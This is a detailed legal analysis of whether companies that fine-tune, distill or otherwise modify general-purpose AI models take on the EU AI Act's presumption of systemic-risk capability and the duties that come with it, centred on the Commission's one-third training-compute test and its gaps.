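# Whether fine-tuners and other modifiers inherit a presumption of dangerous capability

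## Presumed capability and modified models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Because capability is hard to establish from outside, the Act presumes that a model is highly capable if training it took more than a set amount of computation, unless its developer shows otherwise. This rule is fairly simple to apply when one company builds a model from scratch and sells it, but harder when a different company then modifies the model.

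Suppose a software firm in Rotterdam downloads such a model, which its original developer has put online for anyone to copy. The firm trains it for two more weeks on reports about software security flaws, then sells the result to banks under its own name as a security assistant. The law presumed that the downloaded model had dangerous capabilities. If that presumption also covers the assistant, a firm of perhaps thirty people that never saw the original training data must notify the regulator, test the model for large-scale risks, and supply the evidence if it disputes the presumption. If the presumption does not cover the assistant, either the original developer must answer for a product it has never seen, or nobody does.

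The firm is invented, but it could download a real model such as Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that training this model took about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps in which developers count training computation), which is above the legal threshold of 10^25.

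### How a presumption shifts a burden

In most legal disputes, whoever asserts a fact has to prove it, and loses if the evidence is insufficient. A presumption reverses this for one particular fact. The law specifies a trigger that is fairly easy to prove, and once it is proved, the court or regulator treats the presumed fact as true until somebody shows that it is false. For example, many legal systems presume that a missing person is dead after enough years without news. The heirs need to prove only the absence, and anyone who claims that the person is alive must provide the evidence.

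The rule settles what happens while nobody knows whether the missing person is dead, and who has to find out. It does not make death any more likely. Legislators have a good reason to write such a rule when one side would struggle to prove a fact and the other side holds most of the evidence. Both conditions largely hold for a large AI model. The developer knows how much computation it paid for and can run any test, while a regulator starts with neither the records nor the model. Waiting for proof would also take time. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, people may better understand the full range of a model's capabilities only after its release.

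The trigger is training compute, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It is attractive because developers can estimate it fairly easily, even before training ends.

### What the Act presumes, and what follows

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and form part of many different products. The guidelines' indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act classes such a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model) if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate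 a model as a systemic-risk model if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Strictly, the presumption concerns the model's rank among other models, which changes as the best models improve. It does not require presuming that the model can do any specific harmful thing. The presumption relates to danger through the definition of systemic risk, which ties that risk to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that predates the guidelines, gives two examples of such risks: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over autonomous models.

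The threshold is still 10^25 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the consolidated law as at 27 July 2026, the day a package of amendments took effect. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the package neither suspends nor defers the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can change the threshold, and an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year.

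The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

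Crossing 10^25 FLOP adds a good deal to this. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the moment when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since developers allocate computing resources in advance, the notice may fall due before training has finished. The provider may argue in the notification that its model is an exception, and it carries the burden of producing the evidence. Article 55 then requires four kinds of work, which the European Commission lists in its answers to common questions:

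- evaluating the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks
- tracking and reporting serious incidents
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who break the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The firm in Rotterdam would mainly have to keep good records under Article 53, but Article 55 would also require it to run a substantial safety testing programme.

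### Ways of modifying a model

A language model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The original developer sets them in pre-training, a long first run in which the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Almost everything done to the model afterwards starts from those numbers or from the behaviour they produce.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical records or the security reports in the case above. The weights change, usually slightly, and the model gets better at the kind of work the examples show.

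Reinforcement learning after pre-training trains a model on scores rather than on examples to copy. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train a model to be polite and to refuse some requests, and to improve it at mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer.

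In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student learns to imitate the teacher's behaviour but need not contain any of the teacher's weights. It can also be much smaller and have a quite different design.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single model, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights. It usually involves little or no further training, so it takes almost no computation.

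Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and runs on cheaper machines, but it normally loses some accuracy. Quantisation is often done without any further training.

The product of any of these changes is a derivative, and the model before the change is its base model. A modifier here is someone other than the original developer who is not working on the developer's behalf. This restriction matters legally because the European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Meta can therefore fine-tune Llama repeatedly without creating a new model in this sense, but the Commission applies different rules when the Rotterdam firm does the same thing to the same file. Some cases are less clear, such as a customer who fine-tunes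 a model through the developer's online service and never holds a copy. The Commission then assesses case by case who made the modification, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Counting the computation

For most large language models a short formula gives a usable estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments a model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Under the guidelines, providers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%.

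Suppose the base model in the Rotterdam case has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is then 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. If the firm fine-tunes it on one billion tokens, that adds 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/15,000 of the original training compute.

The firm's own contribution is far below both 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. But Article 51(2) refers to cumulative computation, and under the guidelines a developer who builds on existing weights must count the computation used to train them. On the natural reading, the assistant's total is therefore still about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law treated the assistant as a new model with its own provider, the presumption would apply immediately. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the firm is a provider, which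 the Act does not address.

### The gap in the Act

Two recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, come close to addressing the question. Recital 97 says that general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 says that after a modification the provider's obligations should be limited to that modification, for example by adding information about the new training data to the existing documentation. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties by themselves, and no article specifies when a modifier becomes a provider.

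The definition of a provider does not fill this gap, because it depends on what it means to "develop" a model. On a broad reading, anyone who fine-tunes a model and sells it has developed a new one, so a student selling a weekend project could have to notify the Commission. On a narrow reading, only pre-training counts, so a company could rebuild half of a model's behaviour and have no obligations as its provider. The legislators addressed the parallel problem for high-risk AI systems, the finished products that the Act regulates by their use, but wrote no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's account of the amendments, another actor can become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it, and the original provider must then cooperate with that actor.

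Recital 109's limit on modifiers' duties also helps them less with safety testing than with documentation. The original developer can document the base model and the modifier can document only the change, but a safety test has to cover the whole model. To find out whether the Rotterdam assistant can help a criminal break into a bank, a tester has to test the full assistant, even though the firm contributed only a small part of its training. The limit could therefore make the Article 53 duties light while leaving the Article 55 duties almost as heavy as before.

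In questions and answers published before its guidelines, the European Commission called the point at which a modifier becomes a provider "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications", because so many organisations and individuals modify models that others have made. It added that the duties of Article 55 should apply to modifiers only in clearly specified cases, which it did not yet specify. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission conceded that the Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider, and it offered its own interpretation, which does not bind the courts. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, addresses both the regulation of modified general-purpose models and liability for them.

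### Inheriting a capability and inheriting a burden

Much of the debate conflates two questions. One is the factual question of whether a modified model still has the capabilities of its base model, which testers can investigate by giving both models the same tasks. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) address the factual question by looking at changes in modified models' behaviour in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

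The other question is who should have to find out, and who carries the safety duties in the meantime. The answer depends on who holds the relevant evidence, who could have foreseen the change, who can afford the testing, and who profits from the sale, so no test of the model can settle it.

Whether a modified model is likely to be highly capable is a separate question from whether its modifier should have to test it. After one billion tokens of security reports, the Rotterdam assistant very probably retains nearly everything that its base model could do, and may do somewhat better in its own field. But the original developer already has to evaluate the base model under Article 55, and much of a second full evaluation by a small firm would repeat that work. If a modifier instead retrained the same model so heavily that it lost many of its old skills and gained others, it would be much less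 certain that the result still ranked with the most advanced models. The case for making that modifier test it would still be stronger, because nobody else would know what the retraining had produced.

Light modification makes it more certain that a derivative has inherited its base model's dangerous capability, but it weakens at least one reason for shifting the burden of rebuttal to the modifier. The derivative's being as capable as its base is therefore not enough to show that the modifier should have to rebut the presumption. Light modification also doesn't show that the derivative is harmless, since even a small change can make a model more dangerous.

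There are three main views on who should carry the burden. The Commission places it on the modifier once the modification uses more than a third of the base model's training compute. A second view is that the modifier should carry it whenever the change seriously raises the risk, however little compute the change used. The third is that it should stay with the original developer, who would have to anticipate what others will do with the model and answer for the derivatives they make.

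## The Commission's answer: the burden passes above one third of the original compute

On the Commission's reading of the Act, the firm in Rotterdam has no duties as a provider. It used 1/15,000 of its base model's training compute, and the Commission sets the threshold at one third. A modifier above that threshold becomes the provider of the modified model. If the base was a systemic-risk model, the Commission also presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities. A modifier below the threshold normally has no duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

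The Commission sets this out in section 3.2 of its guidelines, and the test itself is in paragraph 60. (Some copies number that paragraph 63, but the cross-references within the guidelines point to 60.)

### From "significant change" to a number

The European Commission starts from the view that a modifier need not become a provider every time it changes a model. It relies on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type. For example, converting a lawnmower into a snow plough might make it a new product, but sharpening its blades does not.

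For AI models, the Commission turns this into a standard of "significant change". A modifier becomes the provider only when its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A significant change in any one of these is enough. For example, retraining could make a model much more useful to an attacker without changing its range of tasks.

Few firms could apply that standard directly. They would have to test both models on a great many tasks and then decide how large a difference is significant. The Commission therefore adds an indicative criterion that needs only arithmetic. A modifier counts as a provider if

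C(modification) > ⅓ × C(base)

where C is training compute. Often a modifier simply continues training all the weights of a dense model on new text. The number of parameters, P, is then the same before and after, and the formula 6 × P × D gives

C(modification) / C(base) = (6 × P × D(modification)) / (6 × P × D(base)) = D(modification) / D(base)

The size of the model cancels out, so in this common case the modifier exceeds the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

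Suppose a developer trained a dense base model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier that trains it on one billion more tokens, roughly the text of several thousand books, uses 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The threshold is one third of the original compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the modifier would have to train on 5,000 times as much text to reach it.

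The compute a modifier must count depends on the class of model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute means only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. For a systemic-risk model, it means cumulative compute, so a modifier that uses the base model to write private training examples must count the compute used to write them, including any it discards. The modifier need not count compute used for safety testing.

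The one-third threshold is inexact because the Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. If a developer estimates its model's training compute at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.2 to 7.8 × 10^25, and a third of it anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^25. A modification of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be above or below the threshold. This uncertainty affects very few firms today, since most modifications use thousands of times less compute than the threshold.

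### When the base model's compute is unknown

A modifier knows or can work out how much compute it used, but it may not know how much the original developer used. The European Commission provides replacement thresholds for modifiers that cannot be expected to know the base model's compute and cannot estimate it. If the base model is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

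These values are usually much stricter than the ordinary test. With a base of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the line is 2 × 10^25 if the modifier knows the figure and 3.3 × 10^24, six times lower, if it does not. The difference is larger for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. With a base of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the line falls from about 2.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, a factor of 80. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the modifier would reach the line after training on about 79 billion tokens instead of about 6.3 trillion.

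An ordinary fine-tuner's compute still falls below the lowest replacement value. The run on one billion tokens described above used 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/80 of that value.

The modifier of an open model can often estimate the original model's compute, because developers frequently publish the number of parameters and training tokens. This is harder for closed models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must record its computational resources in the documentation it keeps for the authorities. The FAQ does not list that figure among the information the developer must give to businesses that build on the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, may therefore have a figure that the modifier needs but cannot get. A developer that keeps its training compute secret also lowers the threshold for everyone who modifies its model,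 without any disadvantage to itself.

### What the modifier takes on

A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold with an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly light duties. Following Recital 109, the European Commission requires it to document only the modification. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The original developer remains responsible for the documentation of the base model.

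If the base was instead a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then comply with the obligations for providers of systemic-risk models, including the safety programme under Article 55. For these models, the Commission does not repeat that the duties cover only the modification.

In most cases the Act's own presumption would lead to the same result. The base model's compute counts towards the total, so a model built on a base above 10^25 FLOP is also above 10^25. The Commission's additional presumption matters when the Commission has designated a smaller model as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities or impact. Suppose it designates a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a modifier spends another 1.5 × 10^24 on it. The total of 5.5 × 10^24 is below the Act's threshold, but the modifier inherits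 the presumption because it has used more than a third of the base model's compute.

The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks, like any other provider of a systemic-risk model. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the modifier arrived at it. Modifiers send it through EU SEND, the online platform described on the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

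There is no intermediate stage. If the original model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that uses 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it doesn't even have to document what it did, while a company that uses 2.1 × 10^25 needs a full safety programme.

The modifier may also have to comply sooner than the original developer. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A company that substantially retrains such a model in late 2026 and sells the result is placing a new model on the market, so on the natural reading it gets no extension. It could have to complete a full risk assessment before the base model's developer must finish its own.

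### Fine-tuning through a developer's own service

Many businesses that fine-tune a model never possess its weights. They upload their examples through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. The developer trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer access to a private version. In a footnote, the European Commission leaves open whether the developer or the customer is the modifier in such cases, though control over the weights may matter.

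If the developer modified the model, the private version is part of the existing model's lifecycle, so the one-third test does not apply and the developer's safety duties extend to it. If the customer modified the model, the test applies, but the customer will almost always have used far less than one third of the original compute. In that case, nobody has provider duties for the private version itself.

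In a typical fine-tuning service, the developer stores the weights, can screen the training examples and can shut down the private version, which suggests that the developer should be responsible for it. But the customer chose the examples and may be the only one who knows their purpose. The Commission does not say how much the customer's choice and knowledge should count.

A customer that did count as the modifier would also have trouble applying the test. It may not know how much computation its run used on the developer's machines, and the Commission's replacement values apply only when the figure for the base model is missing.

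### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission made the test relative because larger models take more compute to train on the same text. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 times as much as one with one billion. Under a fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, for example, a firm could train the smaller model on about 550 billion tokens but the larger one on only about 8 billion. Two firms could therefore make equally deep changes, yet only the one with the larger model would become a provider. A relative threshold treats them alike. It is lower in absolute terms for small models, but modifying a small model also takes less compute, so the Commission sees no reason for firms to avoid small models.

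The threshold is high mainly because of what the original developer can foresee. The developer of a systemic-risk model has to assess the model's risks throughout its life, and knows that others will fine-tune it. It can prepare for small changes by making some itself. For instance, it could train the model on a few billion tokens of virology papers and test whether the model then gives better help with biological weapons. It can't do the same for a training run a third as large as its own, on data it has never seen. The Commission concludes that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a modification changes systemic risk, and that this justifies giving the modifier the duties of Article 55.

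The modifier is also well placed to carry them, because it chose the data, has the finished model and can test it. An organisation that can pay for a third of a frontier model's training can probably pay for safety tests too, while a firm with thirty employees is much less likely to be able to. The Commission doesn't make this last point, but it strengthens the case for using compute, because the amount a modifier spends is some guide to what it can afford.

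For ordinary models, the Commission reasons that a modification of this size probably changes the model enough for authorities and business customers to need new documentation, and that it probably uses enough data to raise copyright questions.

The argument against extra duties below the threshold is that they would cost a lot and achieve little, because thousands of modifiers would mostly repeat work the original developer has already done. These firms are a large part of the European AI industry. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many businesses in the EU do not develop their own general-purpose models. By contrast, *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) reports an estimate that only 11 providers worldwide had models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. The Commission's General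 FAQ presents the high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

The Commission assumes here that the original developer's assessment remains a good guide to the modified model as long as the modification used little compute. It cites no evidence for this in section 3.2. Its foreseeability argument shows why a developer should not have to answer for very large modifications, but does not show that the developer can foresee the effects of all the smaller ones.

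### Legal certainty

Supporters mostly praise the guidelines for making the law predictable. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes their aim as legal certainty across the whole chain of AI companies. In EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen says this certainty will help companies of every size, including start-ups, innovate with confidence.

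The one-third test helps small firms. Before training starts, an engineer at the Rotterdam firm can work out in a few minutes whether two weeks of training on security reports would mean the firm had "developed" a new model, and its investors and customers can check the calculation. Without a number, the firm would have to ask a lawyer, who could not give a definite answer.

A relative test may not be the most predictable one available. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act, wrote that compute thresholds would increase legal certainty. It was describing an earlier proposal with fixed thresholds, which a modifier could have applied with little more than its own computing records. The final test also requires the original model's compute, a figure held by another company. The Commission made the test fairer between large and small models, but some modifiers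 now have to estimate or guess that figure.

### The April 2025 draft

The Commission had published its earlier proposal, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, on 22 April 2025 and invited comments for a month. It set the compute limits for modifiers at a third of the thresholds for classifying a model. At that time the Commission proposed to treat a model as general-purpose from 10^22 FLOP, so anyone who modified such a model using more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have had the ordinary duties of a provider. If the original model was already classified as a systemic-risk model, the systemic-risk duties would have begun at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

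The draft also presumed that a modifier was the provider of a systemic-risk model, with the duties that follow, if the base model's compute was below 10^25 FLOP but the combined compute of the base model and the modification exceeded it. This applied only if the modifier knew the base model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it.

The table shows how much computation (in FLOP) a modifier could use under each version before it became a provider, assuming the modifier knows the base model's compute.

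| Base model | Draft: ordinary duties above | Draft: systemic-risk duties above | Final guidelines: provider above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 3.6 × 10^25 (Rotterdam case) | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |

The final guidelines are far more lenient than the draft towards modifiers of large models. The Rotterdam firm used 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train on one billion tokens, just below the draft's line for ordinary duties. It would have crossed that line with 1.4 billion tokens, but under the final guidelines it could train on nearly 5 trillion without crossing the line.

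Part of the difference comes from a change elsewhere in the guidelines. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission raised the threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. The Commission said it did so because several of the small models it had used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

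The Commission also stopped applying the compute test to developers who modify their own models. Under the draft, a developer that used more than a third of the relevant threshold on further training would have created a distinct model, which would have needed its own documentation and, for systemic-risk models, its own risk assessment. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the test now applies only to downstream actors.

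The final text also drops two statements about systemic risk. In its April draft, the European Commission assumed that, at that time, "no downstream modification significantly changes systemic risk". In the final text, it expects instead that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that more may do so later. The draft also explicitly required a modifier with systemic-risk duties to redo the risk assessment for the whole modified model, using whatever information about the original was available. The final text simply requires the modifier to comply with the obligations. Orrick summarises modifiers' duties as limited to the modification, but the Commission states that limit only for documentation, copyright and training data. A modifier would be unwise to assume that the limit also applies to safety testing, which has to cover the whole model.

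### The missing trigger for combined compute

The Commission left the draft's rule on combined compute out of the final guidelines and gives no reason in section 3.2. It had explained in April why the rule was needed. If the base model is below 10^25 FLOP, its developer has no duty to assess systemic risk. If a modifier then raises the total compute above that threshold without becoming a provider, the Act presumes that the resulting model is among the most capable, but nobody has to check what risks it poses.

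If a base model is trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a modification uses another 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the Act's threshold. But a third of the base model's compute is about 2.67 × 10^24, so the modification stays below the Commission's one-third line. The modifier would have had all the systemic-risk duties under the draft but has none under the final guidelines.

For a single modification, this can happen only within a narrow range. A modifier below the line can raise the total to at most 4/3 of the base model's compute, so the base must have used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the total to pass 10^25. If the base used less, any modifier that takes the total past 10^25 must have crossed the one-third line and become a provider, and the Act's own presumption then applies to its model. The Commission may have decided that the remaining gap was too small to need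 a separate rule, but it did not say so in the guidelines.

The replacement values also have the odd effect that a modifier's duties can depend on whether it can find out or estimate the base model's compute. A modifier that knows its base used 8 × 10^24 FLOP can use 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it without taking on any duties. Another modifier that does the same thing but can't find out or estimate the base's compute becomes a provider, because it is far above the replacement value of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. It would have the ordinary duties of documentation and copyright, and no way of knowing that its model had also passed the threshold for systemic risk.

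Successive modifiers widen the gap. The Commission compares each modification with "the original model", but it does not explain which model that is when a company modifies one that another company has already modified. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company adds 30% (1.8 × 10^25), and a second company then adds 30% to the result. The second company's 30% is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the original is the developer's model, or 2.34 × 10^25 if it is the first company's modified version, which embodies 7.8 × 10^25. Together the two companies have added 60% or 69% of the developer's compute, and neither has passed the one-third threshold.

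On the latter reading, total compute grows by a factor of 1.3 each time. After three such modifications it is about 2.2 times the original, so the modifiers have together done more of the training than the developer. The developer is not responsible for their work, because the lifecycle of its model includes only what it does itself or has others do on its behalf.

Successive modifications could also take a model past 10^25 FLOP from a lower starting point. If one company adds 30% to a base of 6 × 10^24 FLOP and a second adds 30% to the new total, the compute rises to 7.8 × 10^24 and then to about 1.01 × 10^25. The draft would have made both companies ordinary providers, since each used far more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP. It would probably also have made the second company a provider of a systemic-risk model, if that company could be expected to know the total. The final guidelines contain no rule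 for adding up the compute used by different modifiers.

A single company that modified a model in two runs, each using 30% of the original compute, would have a weaker case for counting them separately. The Commission treats a developer's own later training as part of a single model's development, and the same reasoning suggests adding a modifier's runs together. But the Commission has not said so, and a corporate group could try to divide the work among its subsidiaries.

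All these cases require enormous amounts of computation. Adding 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model with 70 billion parameters means training it on about 6 trillion tokens. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third threshold as quite high for now, with few modifications likely to meet it. In the guidelines, the Commission calls the criterion primarily forward-looking, and its gaps also matter mainly for future modifications.

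### Indication, presumption or rule

The draft presumed that a modifier above the one-third threshold was a provider, so the modifier would have had to show that it was not. In the final version, crossing the threshold is only an "indicative criterion", meaning evidence of a significant change. If the modifier disputes that the change is significant, the Commission would seem to need an argument about the model itself. The firmer presumption in section 3.2, that the modified model has high-impact capabilities, applies only once the modifier is a provider.

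Lawyers have read the new wording in different ways. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes a case-by-case assessment in which a significant change "will generally be presumed" above one third of the original compute. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, such a change "is assumed". BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary on an Italian university's law site, is closer to the final text in saying that a modifier above the threshold is likely to become the provider.

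The Commission's General FAQ has added to the confusion. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Read alone, this makes the one-third threshold a fixed rule, but the same page later says that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary.

A company could use 40% of the base model's compute to train on text much like the original data and end up with nearly the same model. It could argue from the wording of the guidelines that there was no significant change. Another company might use 5% and greatly increase the model's ability to attack computer networks. The Commission could argue that this was a significant change in systemic risk, which made the company a provider, although the company would have good reason to complain that this contradicted the FAQ. The guidelines contain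 no example of either kind. The Commission gives explicit exceptions in both directions for the separate 10^23 criterion, so it could easily have done the same here.

The guidelines do not bind courts. The European Commission states that it will enforce the Act according to the guidelines, but that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. If a modifier challenged a fine, the judges would have to decide what it means to "develop" a model under the Act. They might accept one third as a reasonable threshold, but they could also hold that much smaller modifications count as developing a model, or that even large ones do not. The guidelines also don't apply to other EU laws, including those on liability. If the Rotterdam assistant caused a bank to lose money, the firm could not defend itself by arguing that it used only 1/15,000 of the original compute.

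### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, demand information from them, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks and have a model recalled from the market. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, the Commission can still designate the model as one and fine the provider for the omission.

The Commission has to find a modifier before it can use these powers against it. A company that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold will not notify the Commission, and the original developer of an open model may not know the company exists. The Act lets businesses that build on a model complain about its provider, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models. Both channels depend on someone outside the company noticing that a product contains a heavily modified model.

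Early enforcement has focused on broader questions. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to requests it had sent in late August about their safety and security measures. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them is a modifier.

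The rules appear stable so far. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 18 July 2025, and BioDiritto dates their enactment to November of that year. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April and 18 July, but these are probably mistakes rather than signs of a revision. It describes the 2025 threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's list of the amendments that took effect in July 2026 includes no change to the compute thresholds.

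If the Commission raises the 10^25 threshold, the replacement value for systemic-risk models will rise too, because the Commission defined it as a third of whatever the threshold is at the time. The ordinary one-third test will not change, since it depends only on the base model's compute. The Commission has also reserved the right to change the test as technology and the market develop, or to withdraw the guidelines.

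## The view that any serious rise in risk should shift the burden to the modifier

The Commission's one-third test exempts a company that makes a powerful model much more dangerous with only an afternoon of training. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, argue in *Computer Law & Security Review* that such a company should carry a provider's duties. Their article combines an argument about the AI Act with a method that manufacturers use to work out how a product might fail. They would keep the one-third compute test but also shift the burden to the modifier when a change seriously raises risk.

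They were responding to the Commission's April 2025 draft, but they describe its limit as a third of the compute used for the original model. That is closer to the final guidelines than to the draft, so most of their criticism still applies. They also approved of the draft's rule on combined compute because it stopped companies from escaping the systemic-risk duties by splitting a model's development among themselves. The Commission later dropped that rule.

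### The analogy with Article 25

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as software that sorts job applications, becomes its provider. As Hacker and Holweg summarise the Act's definition, a modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment (the check a system must pass before sale) did not cover it, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. The amount of computation is irrelevant, so an employer who retrained such a system on its own past hiring decisions could become the provider even if the training run was short.

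Article 25 does not mention modified general-purpose models, so Hacker and Holweg apply it to those models by analogy. They rely on Recital 109, which says that when a model is modified, the provider's obligations should be limited to that modification. The recital could mean only that an original developer who updates its own model has limited extra work. It could also mean that anyone who modifies a model may become a provider, with duties limited to the change.

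They find the second reading much stronger. The original developer often doesn't know that someone has fine-tuned its model, so it makes little sense to place the duties on the developer alone. The recital also refers to obligations along the value chain (the series of companies that build on one another's work), which implies that more than one company has duties.

Their main example shows what could happen under the other reading, in which only original developers can be providers. An organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from the online forum 4chan, producing a chatbot that mostly spreads hate. The organisation would not have to assess or reduce the risks under Article 55. The original developer would not have to assess the result either, because it did not do the fine-tuning. The Act's rules for businesses that use high-risk systems would not apply, because the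 chatbot is not a high-risk system. Nobody would have to do the safety work that the Act normally requires for such a model.

The gap exists, but it is slightly smaller than the example suggests. The original developer would probably have to consider abusive fine-tuning in general, because it is easy to foresee when a model is downloadable, but nobody would have to test this particular chatbot. It is also unclear whether Article 55 is the right remedy, because it targets risks tied to high-impact capabilities, and a much weaker model can also write abuse.

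The analogy is open to challenge because lawyers usually accept one only where legislators left a gap by accident. Hacker and Holweg concede that the legislators limited Article 25 to high-risk systems, which suggests that the legislators wanted the duties for general-purpose models to fall mainly on original developers. Hacker and Holweg also accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. A modifier facing a fine could add that a penalty needs a firmer legal basis than an analogy supported by a recital.

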